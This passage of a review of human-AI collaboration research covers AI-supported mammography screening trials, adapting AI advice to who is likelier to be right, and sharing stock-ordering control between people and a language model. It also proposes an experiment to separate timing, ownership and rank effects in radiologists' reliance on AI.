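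AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of all cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but based on the interval rates, only about 11 fewer were diagnosed between screenings. Many of the other additional cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, the trial found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most associated with unnecessary treatment.

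Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did not show radiologists the AI's results while they read the scans. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that scans with a high AI score went to a consensus conference even if no radiologist had selected them. ScreenTrustCAD added AI to one radiologist's reading, while a Hungarian study added it to two radiologists' readings. Hernström and colleagues report that in both studies AI raised cancer detection by only 4% to 5% over two radiologists without AI. The increase in MASAI was 29%. They suggest that MASAI did better partly because its radiologists had the AI's information while reading, but the studies also used different software.

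MASAI can't show which part of its workflow helped. The score, the marks, the recall instruction and the number of readers all changed at once. The trial is good evidence for the workflow as a whole, but not for the AI's control over sorting or for reading the image before seeing the marks.

### Choosing the order for each case

A designer doesn't have to use the same order for every case. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, adapted the AI's help to who was likelier to be right. Their participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The program estimated each participant's accuracy in four steps:

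1. The participant judges a small number of cases.
2. The program infers rules that would produce those judgments, and the participant corrects the rules.
3. For a new case, the program finds similar past cases with known answers and applies the participant's rules to them.
4. It calculates how often the rules give the right answer, with more weight on the most similar cases.

If the rules are right on 80% of similar cases and the AI is 70% confident, the participant is probably the better judge. The researchers tested three ways to use this comparison. The first showed people both estimates. The second changed the workflow to encourage people to think independently when they were more likely to be right, and to let the AI's answer anchor them when the AI was more likely to be right. The third used the comparison to decide whether to show people a recommendation.

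In an experiment with 293 participants, all three methods helped people rely on the AI more appropriately than showing only the AI's confidence did, especially when the AI was wrong. The methods also improved accuracy, and participants' ratings of the experience mostly didn't differ.

Learning to defer uses a similar comparison to assign each case to the person or the program, whereas here the person still answers every case. But the program gains authority because it controls what the person sees and when. Withholding a recommendation may also signal rank, since people could learn that it means the program has rated them the better judge. The benefit therefore can't be credited to cognitive forcing alone. The method needs past cases with known answers, and it could overestimate an expert whose rules are good but who is tired.

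### Dividing control over stock orders

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of sharing authority among a person, a conventional algorithm and a language model. In a classroom experiment, 69 people ordered stock for a product in a game. The algorithm recommended orders based on past demand, delivery times and the cost of holding stock. Participants played up to three games, each with a different arrangement.

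| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm decides, no person | 0.376 |
| Language model decides after seeing the algorithm's advice, no person | 0.482 |
| Algorithm recommends, person decides | 0.466 |
| Language model revises the algorithm's advice, person decides | **0.534** |
| Language model decides, person can give guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People did significantly better when they made the final decision than when they guided the language model. Both arrangements used the same kind of advice, but people who made the final decision also had to consider every order, while those who gave guidance could step in only every fourth period. More frequent attention, rather than decision control, could explain some or all of the gain. Baek and colleagues add that a stronger model or a better way to give guidance might narrow or reverse the gap.

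Participants helped partly by noticing when deliveries had gone missing and ordering more. The algorithm kept counting lost orders as incoming stock, and the language model sometimes failed to correct this mistake. The participants' advantage here came from going last and seeing what had happened since the previous order, and they did not have to form an answer before seeing the advice.

The "human alone" group in Baek and colleagues' study already had the algorithm's recommendations. The result they call complementarity therefore shows that adding a language model improved on that arrangement, not that the team beat unaided people. They also estimated that at least 30% to 60% of people, depending on the game, did better with the language model than either they or the model would have done alone. Nobody played the same game both ways, so the researchers calculated these minimums from the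 spread of scores in each group. The average individual gain was clear in only one of the three games.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The veterinary radiologists agreed less with the AI when they answered first, but this can't be credited to forcing alone. They may have thought more carefully, been reluctant to change an answer they had recorded, or taken an AI that commented afterwards less seriously. To separate these causes, researchers would have to use the same scans and the same AI answers, including planted errors, and vary one thing at a time:

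- **Timing:** Radiologists see the AI's answer immediately, after a wait, or after recording their own. The wait should last as long as recording an answer takes, to separate the effect of time from that of committing to an answer.
- **Ownership:** Some radiologists review their own first answer alongside the AI's, while others review a colleague's. Only the first group has an answer of its own to defend.
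- **Rank:** The researchers describe the same AI output as a junior reader's draft or a specialist's review.
- **Control:** If the radiologist does nothing, either the AI's answer or the radiologist's own first answer takes effect.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* comes close to testing the effect of rank. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms that another radiologist or an AI had already marked. They knew whether the marks came from a person or an AI for half of the 220 women but not for the other half. The order of work stayed the same, so the design can isolate the effect of knowing the source.

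Each group would also need the same number of human readings per scan, so that an extra doctor couldn't explain the result. Researchers should record every radiologist's unaided answers weeks earlier, as Kim and colleagues did with the brain scans, so they can calculate how often the AI's advice corrected a wrong answer or changed a right answer to a wrong one.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. To reliably detect a difference as small as 62% versus 66% in correction rates, researchers would need about 2,250 judgments of wrong AI answers in each group, even if the judgments were independent. With 20 planted errors per radiologist, each group would need more than 110 radiologists.
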